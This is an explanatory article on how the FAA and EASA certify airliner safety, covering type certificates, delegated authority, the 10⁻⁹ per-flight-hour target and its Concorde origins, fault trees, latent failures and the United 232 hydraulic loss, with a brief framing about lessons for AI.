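# How civil aviation certifies safety with probability targets and process evidence, and what that offers AI

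## What does it mean to certify an airliner as safe?

Aircraft certification is the process by which a government authority decides whether a type of aircraft meets the safety rules for its class. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. American airliners belong to the transport category. According to the FAA's *Transport Airplanes*, every multi-engine airplane with more than 19 seats, or with a maximum takeoff weight above 19,000 pounds (about 8,600 kilograms), needs approval in that category. Approval rests on calculation, testing, engineering judgement and extensive documentation. The process interests people who work on AI because developers similarly have to decide whether a complicated machine is safe enough before they release it, rather than find out from accidents.

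### What the certificates cover

The central document is the type certificate, in which the authority states that an applicant has shown that a design complies with all applicable requirements. It approves only the design and, as the textbook *Airworthiness* explains, does not authorise any particular aircraft to fly. The FAA's procedural rules, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, define the "type design" as the drawings and specifications, the dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes, and the mandatory maintenance limits.

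A type certificate therefore applies to a fixed description of a machine. A manufacturer that wants to change the description applies for an amended certificate, or for a new one if the FAA finds the change so extensive that it requires a substantially complete investigation. Even an amendment can take years. Boeing's 737 MAX-7, the smallest version of the 737 MAX, got its amended certificate in August 2026, after what the FAA (2026) called almost a decade of extensive review.

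After the design is approved, a production certificate authorises the factory to build it in quantity, once the FAA has examined the manufacturer's quality system. Each aircraft that leaves the factory then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

### Who shows and who finds

FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, from a first briefing to the production certificate. Early on, the FAA sets the "certification basis", the list of rules the aircraft must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day of application, and an application for an airliner stays valid for five years. If the design has a novel feature that existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions to hold it to an equivalent level of safety. The manufacturer then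 drafts certification plans that list the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show compliance with each regulation. FAA staff review those plans and set acceptance criteria before the results come in. Later the FAA audits the factory, inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests.

The manufacturer bears the burden of proof. Under the procedures in the eCFR, it must show that it has complied with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and sign a statement that it has complied. The FAA must then find for itself that the design meets the requirements, or that other factors make up for any it misses. It must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so it can refuse a design that satisfies every written rule but is still dangerous.

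EASA's standards for large airplanes, CS-25, correspond to part 25 of the American regulations. A manufacturer with an FAA type certificate can ask EASA to validate it. Where the standards differ, the design must meet both unless the manufacturer obtains an exemption or equivalent finding. European aircraft reach American airlines through the reverse process. The home authority certifies that the design meets the American requirements or an equivalent level of safety, and the FAA may then issue its own certificate.

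### Delegation to the manufacturer's staff

The FAA does not check all of this evidence itself. Hampton (2015), writing as the US Department of Transportation's assistant inspector general for aviation audits, explained that FAA employees could not oversee every part of an industry with more than 200,000 aircraft, 1,600 approved manufacturers and 5,400 operators. Federal law lets the agency delegate certain functions to private individuals and organisations. Hampton reported that one manufacturer approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

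The FAA delegates work to companies through an Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA. Under the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization*, a group inside the company, called the ODA unit, performs specified functions on behalf of the head of the FAA. Its members work for the firm whose designs they judge, so the company must give them enough authority to do the job and protect them from conflicting duties and other interference. The company must also notify the FAA of any condition in an approved product that the agency could find unsafe. The FAA may inspect the company's facilities and records at any time and for any reason, and may suspend or end the authorisation. FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* describes a dedicated office that has overseen the agency's supervision of these companies since 2019.

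The FAA does not delegate the decision to issue a type certificate. A unit may review design data, find that the design complies and draft the certificate's data sheet, but the FAA must then review the package. *Organization Designation Authorization*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, explains that the FAA issues the certificate only if it agrees with the unit's conclusions. The protection this gives depends on how closely FAA staff examine the package, which became a central question after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

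Europe handles the same shortage of inspectors by approving the design organisation as a whole. According to EASA's *Design Organisations Approvals*, one privilege of approval is that the agency will accept the company's compliance documents without further verification. Early in a project, EASA settles its "level of involvement" and agrees with the company which documents it will accept in this way, though it keeps the right to review any of them.

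Regulators can also withdraw a delegation and restore it gradually. The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval of each aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the second crash, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems (Funk, 2026). In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Their inspectors reached similar findings. In July 2026 the FAA returned the task to Boeing for all new 737 MAX and 787 airplanes (FAA, 2026). This comparison bears on whether finished aircraft match their design, but it doesn't test delegated judgements about the design itself. For the MAX-7, the FAA performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments and crew alerting.

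### The rule and the circular

The key rule for the safety of aircraft systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). It legally requires that the worse a fault's effect on the aircraft, the rarer that effect must be. The most severe effects are catastrophic failure conditions, which would cause multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft. Each of these must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The aircraft must also inform the crew of unsafe conditions in time for them to act, and the applicant must establish the maintenance tasks needed to prevent the dangerous conditions from developing.

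The rule does not specify how a manufacturer should prove any of this, or put a number on "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice with which the agency rewrote the rule in August 2024, defines an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. The well-known figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from a separate advisory circular.

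An advisory circular describes a way of complying with a rule that the FAA is prepared to accept. The current circular for this rule, AC 25.1309-1B, or FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), replaced a 1988 version. The FAA describes its contents as "acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance, without the force of law, so a manufacturer may propose another method. The word "must" in the circular applies only to those who choose its method. Following the circular doesn't guarantee approval, since the FAA may ask for more if it learns that the method would not achieve compliance in a particular case. Most of the detailed practice of airliner safety, including its numbers and its treatment of software, is therefore in voluntary guidance on how to satisfy a mandatory rule.

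### Failures, errors and failure conditions

The circular distinguishes between failures, errors and failure conditions. A failure is an occurrence that leaves a part unable to work as intended, whether it stops working or does the wrong thing. An error is a mistake by the people who specify, design and build a system, or by those who fly and maintain it. Errors may cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that results from one or more failures or errors and affects the aircraft or the people on or near it. When judging a failure condition, engineers consider the phase of flight and external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes. The FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

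Suppose an airliner has three identical computers, any one of which can move the elevator, the surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. If a chip in one computer burns out, that is a failure. The other two computers keep working, and the manufacturer can use experience with many such chips to estimate how often they burn out. Now suppose instead that the engineer who wrote the software requirements overlooked a rare combination of speed and flap setting, so the program computes a wrong command for it. Nothing has broken, but the mistake has been in all three computers since delivery. When that combination occurs, they all run the program as written and move the elevator the wrong way at once.

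The failure condition, loss of control in pitch, could be equally grave in both cases, but the remedies are very different. A fourth computer would add protection against burnt-out chips but not against the mistake, because it would run the same program. Engineers have to find the mistake and correct it. Unlike a chip, the mistake does not wear out or fail at random, so it has no failure rate in the same sense. How often it does harm depends on how often the aircraft meets the situation that the engineer overlooked.

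An applicant can check a simple system by testing it exhaustively. The FAA acknowledges that for a complex system, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. The applicant may then use development assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work has to be more rigorous the worse the possible consequences of a malfunction are.

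### Fail-safe design

The main defence against failures, as distinct from errors, is fail-safe design, which is older than any probability target. Engineers assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and design the aircraft so that the result is not catastrophic. Showing that a part is extremely reliable does not exempt a manufacturer from this requirement. Engineers should also consider further failures later in the same flight and earlier failures that remain undetected. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so if one event can disable three computers, the loss of all three counts as a single failure.

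The circular lists eleven techniques for achieving this, and the regulations contain concrete cases of the main ones:

- Redundancy means more than one independent way of performing a function. An airliner must have at least two independent sources of electrical energy.
- Isolation keeps one event from disabling both the main system and its backup. Where an aircraft has duplicate airspeed indicators, the probes that feed them must sit far enough apart that a collision with one bird cannot damage both.
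- Warnings tell the crew what has failed. Urgent ones must reach the pilots through at least two senses, for instance by light and sound.
- Crew procedures specify what the pilots do next. The applicant has to verify that they will recognise the warning and can be expected to respond correctly in time.
- Margins allow for what nobody foresaw. Where a system failure can put extra load on the structure, the structure must withstand that load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.25 to 1.5, with the higher factor for likelier failures.

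A fail-safe design usually combines at least two techniques, because one alone is seldom adequate. Crew procedures are the hardest to support with evidence, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's error. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the pilots take the corrective action successfully. The assessment can therefore contain a wrong assumption about pilots that is not reflected in any of its numbers.

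The ban on catastrophic single failures has exceptions. Separate rules cover fragments from a burst engine rotor, for example. The FAA will also accept a single failure if it could be catastrophic only in conditions that are extremely remote, or if the failure is so physically implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen.

### After delivery

Certification continues after airlines take delivery. The holder of a type certificate must report certain failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. The list in the eCFR includes engine failures, fires caused by a system fault, and flight control defects that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. If an investigation shows that a design is unsafe and that existing aircraft need a fix, the manufacturer must supply the data for an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to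 operators. Mandatory maintenance also includes scheduled inspections for latent failures, which are neither detected nor announced when they happen.

For some equipment, the service record is a condition of approval. Twin-engine airliners need special permission to fly routes far from any diversion airport. For those permitted to fly more than 180 minutes away, the manufacturers must issue whatever service information operators need to keep in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over the world fleet, to one per 100,000 engine-hours. That rate is high enough to measure in service, since a hundred such aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, accumulate 800,000 engine-hours a year and would have about eight shutdowns at the permitted rate. Catastrophic failure conditions must be so much rarer that no comparable count is available.

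Accidents also change the rules, but much more slowly. In 1999 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, recommended that future airliners have a reliably redundant system for moving the rudder. The FAA addressed that recommendation 25 years later, in the same 2024 rulemaking that revised section 25.1309.

### Two kinds of evidence

The case for an airliner's systems uses both numerical and process evidence. For the numerical evidence, engineers combine the rates at which parts fail in tests and in service into a probability per flight hour for each dangerous failure condition. Process evidence consists of records of how a system was specified, built, reviewed and tested. It is the main evidence for software, where the danger lies in errors. The FAA uses the numbers to supplement qualitative judgement based on engineering and operational experience, and says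 that a design that meets them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. A calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a condition is extremely improbable, because its inputs and methods are too uncertain. In a few cases, the FAA exempts equipment from the probability requirement. Evacuations happen for so many reasons that the agency could not define scenarios in which to assess the failure of equipment such as emergency lighting, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

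## Where does the figure of one in a billion per flight hour come from?

The figure goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. British regulators wanted to limit how often an aircraft's systems could cause a severe accident, and they started from the accident rate of their day. The FAA sets out their reasoning in an appendix to its circular. It has three steps:

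1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. About 10 percent of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. Systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. An aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions that stem from its systems. An equal share for each is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion.

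The regulators added the third step later. The Concorde standard limited the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to 10⁻⁷ but gave no figure for any one of them, because it relied on fail-safe design to keep single failures from being catastrophic. During certification, the regulators found it onerous and somewhat impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an earlier European version of the guidance, explains that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets a total until engineers have analysed all its systems numerically. A fixed share for each condition lets them judge one system at a time. The British put that share into their national requirements, and the FAA largely adopted the values in its first circular on the subject in 1982.

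Only the first step rests on an observed rate, which regulators rounded to the nearest power of ten. The 10 percent was a rough estimate. Holding new aircraft to the resulting 10⁻⁷ was a policy choice, which the European text justifies only by calling it reasonable. The same text says that regulators "arbitrarily" assumed a hundred failure conditions. They divided the total equally for convenience, since nothing suggests that the conditions are equally likely. An aircraft with a thousand catastrophic failure conditions, all at the limit, would have a combined rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, as high as the rate for all severe accidents in the first step.

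### Severity classes and their limits

The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to the gravest of five severity classes. Engineers classify each failure condition by its effects on the aircraft, its occupants and its crew, and the class determines how probable the condition may be. The FAA states the limits both in words and in numbers:

| Class | Typical effects | Limit in words | Limit per flight hour |
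|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable: expected at least once in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, significantly more work for the crew, physical distress and possibly injuries | Remote: not expected on each aircraft, but may occur several times in the total life of a number of aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁵ |
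| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to be relied on, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: not expected on each aircraft, but may occur a few times in the total life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the total life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ |

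"Multiple" here means two or more deaths. A condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing normally counts as catastrophic. Each class above minor has a limit a hundred times stricter than the class below it. Manufacturers don't have to calculate anything for minor conditions, because the FAA considers ordinary industry practice enough to meet the limit. The British scheme included the hazardous class and European regulators kept it, but the FAA didn't add it to its own rule until 2024.

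### Average probability per flight hour

All these limits are averages. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is predicted to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their expected total flight hours. In practice, engineers usually calculate the probability that the condition occurs on a typical flight and divide it by the length of that flight. If the probability is five in a billion on a flight of 2.5 hours, the average is two in a billion per hour.

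An average can hide flights on which the risk is much higher. A slow fluid leak, for example, may be harmless on a flight of average length but critical on a longer one, and the FAA then expects the applicant to use a better model than the average flight. When a condition matters only in one phase, such as landing, the FAA has the applicant divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. For an aircraft whose flights average ten hours, this makes the limit ten times stricter than dividing by the average flight length would.

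The result of two in a billion exceeds the limit for a catastrophic condition but could still pass. The limits are "on the order of" the stated values, which the FAA interprets as within a factor of three for hazardous and catastrophic conditions and within a factor of two for major ones. It may accept a larger factor case by case. The FAA allows this tolerance because data on component failures are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, but it still expects applicants to handle that uncertainty conservatively.

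### A dispute over the calculation

The published appendix on how to calculate the average is incoherent, according to MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, by a co-author of the latest edition of the industry's guide to safety assessment methods. The FAA's 2022 draft essentially matched the method that Europe had used for about 20 years. After the public had commented on the draft, the agency rewrote the step that averages the probability over many flights. For a latent failure, the new formula divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the number of flights, whereas a true average would divide the sum of the probabilities for all the flights.

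The critic suspects that the FAA meant to count how often a latent failure arises, rather than how often aircraft fly with it, which is what matters. Suppose a hidden failure leaves an aircraft one further failure away from catastrophe, and it arises seven times over a fleet's life. If mechanics find it after 10 flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights in that state. If they inspect only every 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000, a thousand times the exposure, even though the failure arises no more often.

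The FAA's treatment of latent failures elsewhere in the circular supports this view, since it multiplies the failure rate by the time the failure may go undetected. The objection to the one-hour rule for single flight phases is more debatable. According to MathPages, the fundamental measure of risk in transport is deaths per passenger-mile, so engineers should always divide by the actual flight length to treat short-haul and long-haul aircraft alike. Because the circular is voluntary, manufacturers can propose the European method instead.

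### What the limit means for a fleet

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Together they fly 90 million hours. If a catastrophic failure condition is exactly at the limit, the expected number of occurrences is 90 million × 10⁻⁹ = 0.09. The chance that it never happens is about 91 percent, which fits the definition of "extremely improbable".

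Suppose the type has a hundred such conditions, all independent and all at the limit. Although each condition meets its target, the expected number of catastrophes is 9, and the chance that the fleet avoids them all is about 1 in 8,000. If every condition used the full tolerance of three in a billion, the expected number would be 27. The British total of 10⁻⁷ per hour also implies 9 catastrophes for a fleet of this size. At the British starting rate of one severe accident per million hours, the same fleet would have had 90 from all causes.

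A target for each condition therefore limits the total probability only if the number of conditions is also limited, or if most conditions are much rarer than required. The circular requires a review of the aircraft as a whole but sets no numerical limit on the sum. The permitted total also depends on how engineers define the conditions, since splitting one into three triples the probability allowed for it. New functions can raise the permitted total too, by adding catastrophic conditions. Yet the FAA introduced the numbers mainly to stop the growing number of safety-critical systems from making a catastrophic accident more likely.

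### What the FAA says the number is not

The values in the circular are a tool for evaluating particular hazards, and the FAA limits their use to hazards that are "statistically controllable". The agency states that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

The FAA does not accept a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. For example, a manufacturer could not rely on such a calculation for a condition that had already occurred on a similar aircraft in similar circumstances.

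The one-in-a-billion figure also doesn't apply to single failures, which the British regulators excluded from the start. The FAA's exception for physically implausible failures doesn't depend on the figure either, because the agency doesn't allow probabilistic methods for judging whether a failure is implausible.

### How the target compares with accident rates

Few published accident statistics count by flight hour, but Boeing's figures for large jets allow a comparison. Its *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three fatal accidents in 78.3 million flight hours in 2025, or about one per 26 million hours. It excludes accidents caused by hostile acts, aircraft built in China or the former Soviet Union, and accidents of undetermined cause, such as the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people. Including that crash raises the rate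 to about one per 20 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The 2025 rate of fatal accidents from all causes was thus about half the 10⁻⁷ that the British regulators allowed for systems alone. It was about a twentieth of their starting figure for severe accidents, although "severe" and "fatal" may not cover quite the same events. The rate is not directly comparable with 10⁻⁹, which is the limit for one failure condition on one type of aircraft.

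Other organisations publish rates per flight, and their results differ because they count different aircraft and events. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), which includes turboprops, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, reports 85 accidents and a rate of 2.2 per million departures in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. But its fatal accident rate, 0.11 per million departures, is about half of what IATA's figures imply.

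Accidents are now so rare that a single crash can dominate a year's figures. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO's fatal accident rate fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, mostly because of the Air India crash. Averages over several years are more informative. IATA puts the rate at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

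This is a good record, but it mostly reflects hazards other than failed equipment. Boeing lists 31 fatal jet accidents from 2016 to 2025. An industry and government group assigned each to one main category, with three under failures of systems other than engines and two under engine failures. Runway accidents and loss of control in flight were more common. Three in 31 is close to the 10 percent that the British regulators assumed in the 1960s, but the count depends on how the group classifies accidents. For example, a system on the aircraft contributed to the first 737 MAX crash, which involved an Indonesian airline in 2018. The group must have put that crash in another category, because it lists no system failures among the fatal accidents of Asian and Pacific airlines.

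Even a perfect service record could not confirm that an individual failure condition meets the figure. The jets in Boeing's statistics have flown a total of 1,969 million hours since 1959. If they had all shared a failure condition exactly at the limit, it would have been expected to occur only about twice. A single type provides much less evidence. If an engineer judged a condition to be at the limit when it was actually ten times more likely, there would still be a 41 percent chance that it never occurred in the example fleet's 90 million hours.

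The FAA argues that the Concorde values should be kept because fail-safe design, qualitative judgement and numerical guidance have together produced acceptable safety in service. The service record supports that combination, but it can't show how much of the safety comes from the numerical guidance.

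## How do engineers show that an aircraft system meets its target?

Engineers show that a system meets its target mainly by analysis. They identify which failure conditions the system could cause and work out which faults in its parts would lead to them. Then they look for single events that could make several parts fail at once. The FAA accepts a set of standard methods for this work, which the aerospace industry guide ARP4761 describes.

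To see how the methods fit together, suppose that two identical channels control an airliner's elevators. Each channel has its own computer, power supply and actuator (the device that moves the elevators), and either channel can control them alone.

| Step | Takes in | Produces | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional hazard assessment | The functions of the aircraft and its systems | Failure conditions, each with a severity class | Whether the list is complete, and how bad each effect would be |
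| Failure modes and effects analysis | The parts of a design and the ways each can fail | The effect of each failure on the system and the aircraft | Which ways of failing are foreseeable |
| Fault tree | One failure condition and the failure rates of the parts | The combinations of failures that cause it, and its probability | Which rates apply, and which failures are independent |
| Common cause analysis | The layout of the equipment, outside hazards, shared designs and procedures | Grounds for treating failures as independent, or changes to the design | Which shared causes to look for, and how much protection is enough |

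Engineers go through these steps on the preliminary design, to find out what it must achieve, and again on the final design, to check that it does. Finally, they assess all the aircraft's systems together. The effort depends on how severe a failure would be and how novel the system is. For a minor failure condition, a review of the design and installation is usually enough. Even for a catastrophic one, the FAA may accept engineering judgement without a calculation if the installation is very simple and conventional.

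### Functional hazard assessment

The functional hazard assessment starts from what the aircraft has to do rather than from its parts, so engineers can begin it before a detailed design exists. For each function, they consider what would happen if the aircraft lost it, and what would happen if it malfunctioned. The elevator system has at least four failure conditions:

- Both channels stop working. The pilots lose normal control of pitch, which is catastrophic.
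- The elevators move without a command. This is also catastrophic if the movement is large enough.
- One channel stops working and the crew know it. The aircraft still flies normally but has lost its safety margin, so engineers might class this as major.
- The warning that a channel has stopped does not work. The FAA expects applicants to class the loss of such a warning as major unless they can show otherwise.

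The FAA describes the severity classification as "necessarily qualitative", because it depends on what experienced engineers and pilots expect to happen. They have to consider the phase of flight, the weather, the crew's workload and whether another system could take over. They also have to consider combined failures, because if one fault disables several systems, effects that are each minor or major may together be catastrophic.

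Engineers calculate probabilities only for conditions on the list. The next step may reveal a missing condition because it starts from the parts.

### From failed parts to a probability

In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects up through the system. For example, a dead power supply stops one channel, while a computer fault might stop the channel or make it send a wrong command. Modern microcircuits have too many elements to analyse one by one, so engineers often analyse blocks of functions instead. They can allow for the lost detail by assuming that every failure of a block causes the harmful effect being analysed.

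This kind of analysis can still miss unusual faults. The FAA warns that it typically covers only the dominant failure modes, and gives an intermittent short circuit that prevents a monitor from detecting a fault in the signal it checks as an example of what it could miss.

Where possible, engineers take failure rates from service experience with the same or similar parts in a similar environment. They use the steady rate of a part's middle life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in, and they may schedule replacements to keep parts within that period. Where the data are poor, the applicant should add a margin or show the conclusion doesn't depend on the uncertain values. Suppose a computer in the example fails four times in a million hours, and a power supply and an actuator three times each. Any of these failures stops the channel, so a channel fails ten times in a million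 hours, or once in 100,000 hours.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. Engineers put one failure condition at the top and branch downwards to its causes. At an "or" branch any one cause is enough, and for rare events they can add the probabilities. At an "and" branch all the causes must occur together, and they multiply the probabilities, provided that the causes are independent. For the loss of both channels on a two-hour flight, the calculation is:

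1. The chance that a given channel fails during the flight is 2 × 10⁻⁵.
2. The chance that both fail is (2 × 10⁻⁵)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.
3. Dividing by two hours gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, or two in 10 billion.

This is a fifth of the limit for a catastrophic condition. Engineers can also use the tree without numbers, to list its "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the condition at the top. This tree has nine, each pairing one of three parts in the first channel with one of three in the second. A cut set with only one event would mean that a single failure could cause a catastrophe, which the rule forbids.

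Some trees also include events outside the system, such as bad weather or a fire. The FAA publishes probabilities for these that applicants may use without further justification, such as 3.5 cargo compartment fires per 100 million flight hours. Engineers should use a probability of one for most conditions the aircraft is meant to handle, such as ordinary icing.

### How much depends on independence

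The multiplication in the second step is valid only if one channel's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that stops both channels at once. The probability of losing both is then about 1 percent of 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 500 times the first result and 100 times the limit. Over its 90 million flight hours, the example fleet from the previous section would have about nine catastrophes on average from this one condition. If the channels failed independently, the chance of even one would be about 2 percent.

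The usual ways of making a system more reliable help little here. With a third channel, the chance of all the channels failing independently would be negligible, but if the shared cause stops all three, the probability of total failure remains one in 10 million. Using parts that fail a tenth as often would make independent failure of both channels a hundred times less likely. But if the 1 percent share stayed the same, failure from a shared cause would become only ten times less likely, so the system would still exceed the limit by a factor of ten.

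The original parts would meet the limit only if shared causes accounted for no more than about one in 10,000 channel failures. Service experience can't establish so small a share in advance, because the example fleet would have only about 1,800 channel failures over its whole life, most of them years after certification. Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue that the channels fail independently.

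The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless they are shown to be independent. A shared cause that stops both elevator channels would therefore normally make the design unacceptable, even if that cause were rare enough to meet the numerical limit.

### Searching for common causes

Engineers use three analyses to examine independence, each with a different starting point. In a zonal safety analysis, they go through the aircraft one area at a time and consider everything installed there, whichever system it belongs to. They check clearances, cable routing, interference between systems and mistakes that mechanics could make. A failure that one system can tolerate may damage a neighbouring system. In the example, they might find that both computers sit in the same bay and depend on the same cooling air.

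A particular risk analysis starts from an event outside the system, such as a fire, a fluid leak, a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning or fragments from a broken rotating machine. Engineers follow each event through the aircraft and record what it could damage, either directly or through a chain of effects. For example, the same fragment may hit two cables even if they run far apart through most of the fuselage.

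In a common mode analysis, engineers check whether the failures in each combination in the fault tree are independent. They look for shared mistakes in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance. For example, the same mechanic might fit both actuators incorrectly. Both computers in the example also run the same program, so an error in it could affect both channels. Separately written versions would help only to the extent that their errors differ.

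These analyses lead mainly to protective measures, such as moving a cable, adding a shield or providing a second source of power. According to the FAA, the analyses must show either that the failures are independent or that any remaining dependence is acceptable. They may also reveal failures that nobody would otherwise have foreseen. But engineers can protect a system only against the shared causes they think of, and only as well as they understand those causes' effects.

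### Latent failures and the 2024 rule

The calculation for the elevators also assumed that both channels were working at takeoff. Suppose instead that the second channel is a standby, used only when the first one fails, and that its own failure triggers no warning. Mechanics test it every 100 flight hours. By the end of that interval, the chance that it has failed is about 100 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 1,000. The first channel still fails once in 100,000 hours, so the probability of losing both is then one in 100 million per hour. That is 50 times the original result, although no part has become less reliable.

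Before the 2024 System Safety Assessments rule, regulations allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft on which a hidden failure and one further failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers specified inspections to find hidden failures as industry practice, but no rule required them to.

The new rule deals with "significant" latent failures, which could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The applicant must eliminate these as far as practical, for instance by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. Where that is impractical, the applicant must minimise how long the failure can stay hidden. An automatic test at each start-up does this better than an inspection at long intervals. This duty does not apply if the system would meet its targets even with the hidden failure already present.

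The rule is stricter where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The applicant must then show three things, in addition to meeting the ordinary limit:

- It is impractical to make the system tolerate more faults.
- Once a hidden failure is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe is "remote", which means on the order of one in 100,000 per hour or less.
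- The probabilities of all the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure add up to no more than one in 1,000.

The FAA explains that these limits balance because the chance of a hidden failure, multiplied by the rate of the remaining failure, has to be about one in a billion per hour. If the chance of a hidden failure is one in 1,000, the remaining rate has to be about one in a million per hour. If the remaining rate is one in 100,000 per hour, the chance of a hidden failure can be only one in 10,000. The elevator system would reach this second combination if mechanics tested the standby every ten hours instead of every 100.

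A design can meet the one-in-a-billion limit and still fail the new test. In one of the FAA's examples, an active failure occurs once in 10 million hours, and a hidden one has a four in 1,000 chance of being present. The combined probability is four in 10 billion per hour, which is within the limit, but the hidden failure is four times as likely as the one in 1,000 allowed. Without this restriction, the average risk across a fleet could be low even if some aircraft flew for long periods with no protection against the next failure. The rules still permit a risk of one in 100,000 per hour on such flights, which is 10,000 times the limit for the average.

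The FAA had proposed applying the one-in-1,000 figure to all significant latent (hidden) failures wherever practical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover even hidden failures that need several others to do harm. The agency agreed and kept the figure as a legal requirement only for the two-failure cases. For the rest, meeting the figure is one accepted way to show that a failure would stay hidden for a short enough time. The safety analysis relies on the mandatory inspections, so an airline that skips one invalidates part of the analysis.

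### Credit for what pilots do

Pilots can prevent many failures from becoming accidents, and applicants may take credit for this in both the qualitative and the numerical analysis. The FAA allows credit if the response requires no exceptional skill or strength and doesn't interfere with other safety tasks. The applicant must also verify that the system gives the expected indication. Pilots and human factors specialists help judge how the crew will respond to it, if necessary with tests in a simulator or in flight. The FAA wants applicants to consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, and it does not accept crew action as a substitute for sound design.

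The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify pilot error, so the calculation assumes that an accepted pilot response will always succeed. This assumption matters most when the response changes the severity class. Suppose that a fault in the elevator system would be catastrophic if the pilots did nothing, but only major if they switched off the faulty channel. Assuming that they will switch it off raises the permitted rate of the fault from one in a billion to one in 100,000 per hour.

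At that higher rate, if pilots failed to respond correctly once in 100 times, a catastrophe would occur once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit. To stay within the limit, they could fail no more than once in 10,000 times. A few simulator sessions can't show that pilots are this reliable, particularly when they expect something to go wrong. Assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond were later central to the investigation of the 737 MAX.

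### United Airlines 232

On 19 July 1989, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago lost all three of its hydraulic systems after a single engine failure. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), each system drew its power from a different engine and was intended to provide full control even if the other two failed. The designers had routed the systems' pipes separately and kept some of them out of the likely path of engine fragments. The pilots had no way to move the control surfaces by hand.

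Suppose each of three systems failed once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. But the systems all came together in the tail, next to the third engine. When that engine's large front fan disk broke apart at 37,000 feet, fragments cut the pipes of two systems in the right half of the tailplane. The third system lost its pumps and hoses, which were attached to the engine. The crew deployed an emergency generator to run a backup pump, but there was no fluid left to pump.

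The pilots steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died by the official count, which excludes a passenger who died of his injuries 31 days later. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought a total hydraulic loss so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. After other DC-10 pilots attempted the landing in a simulator, the NTSB concluded that training could not have enabled a crew to land safely.

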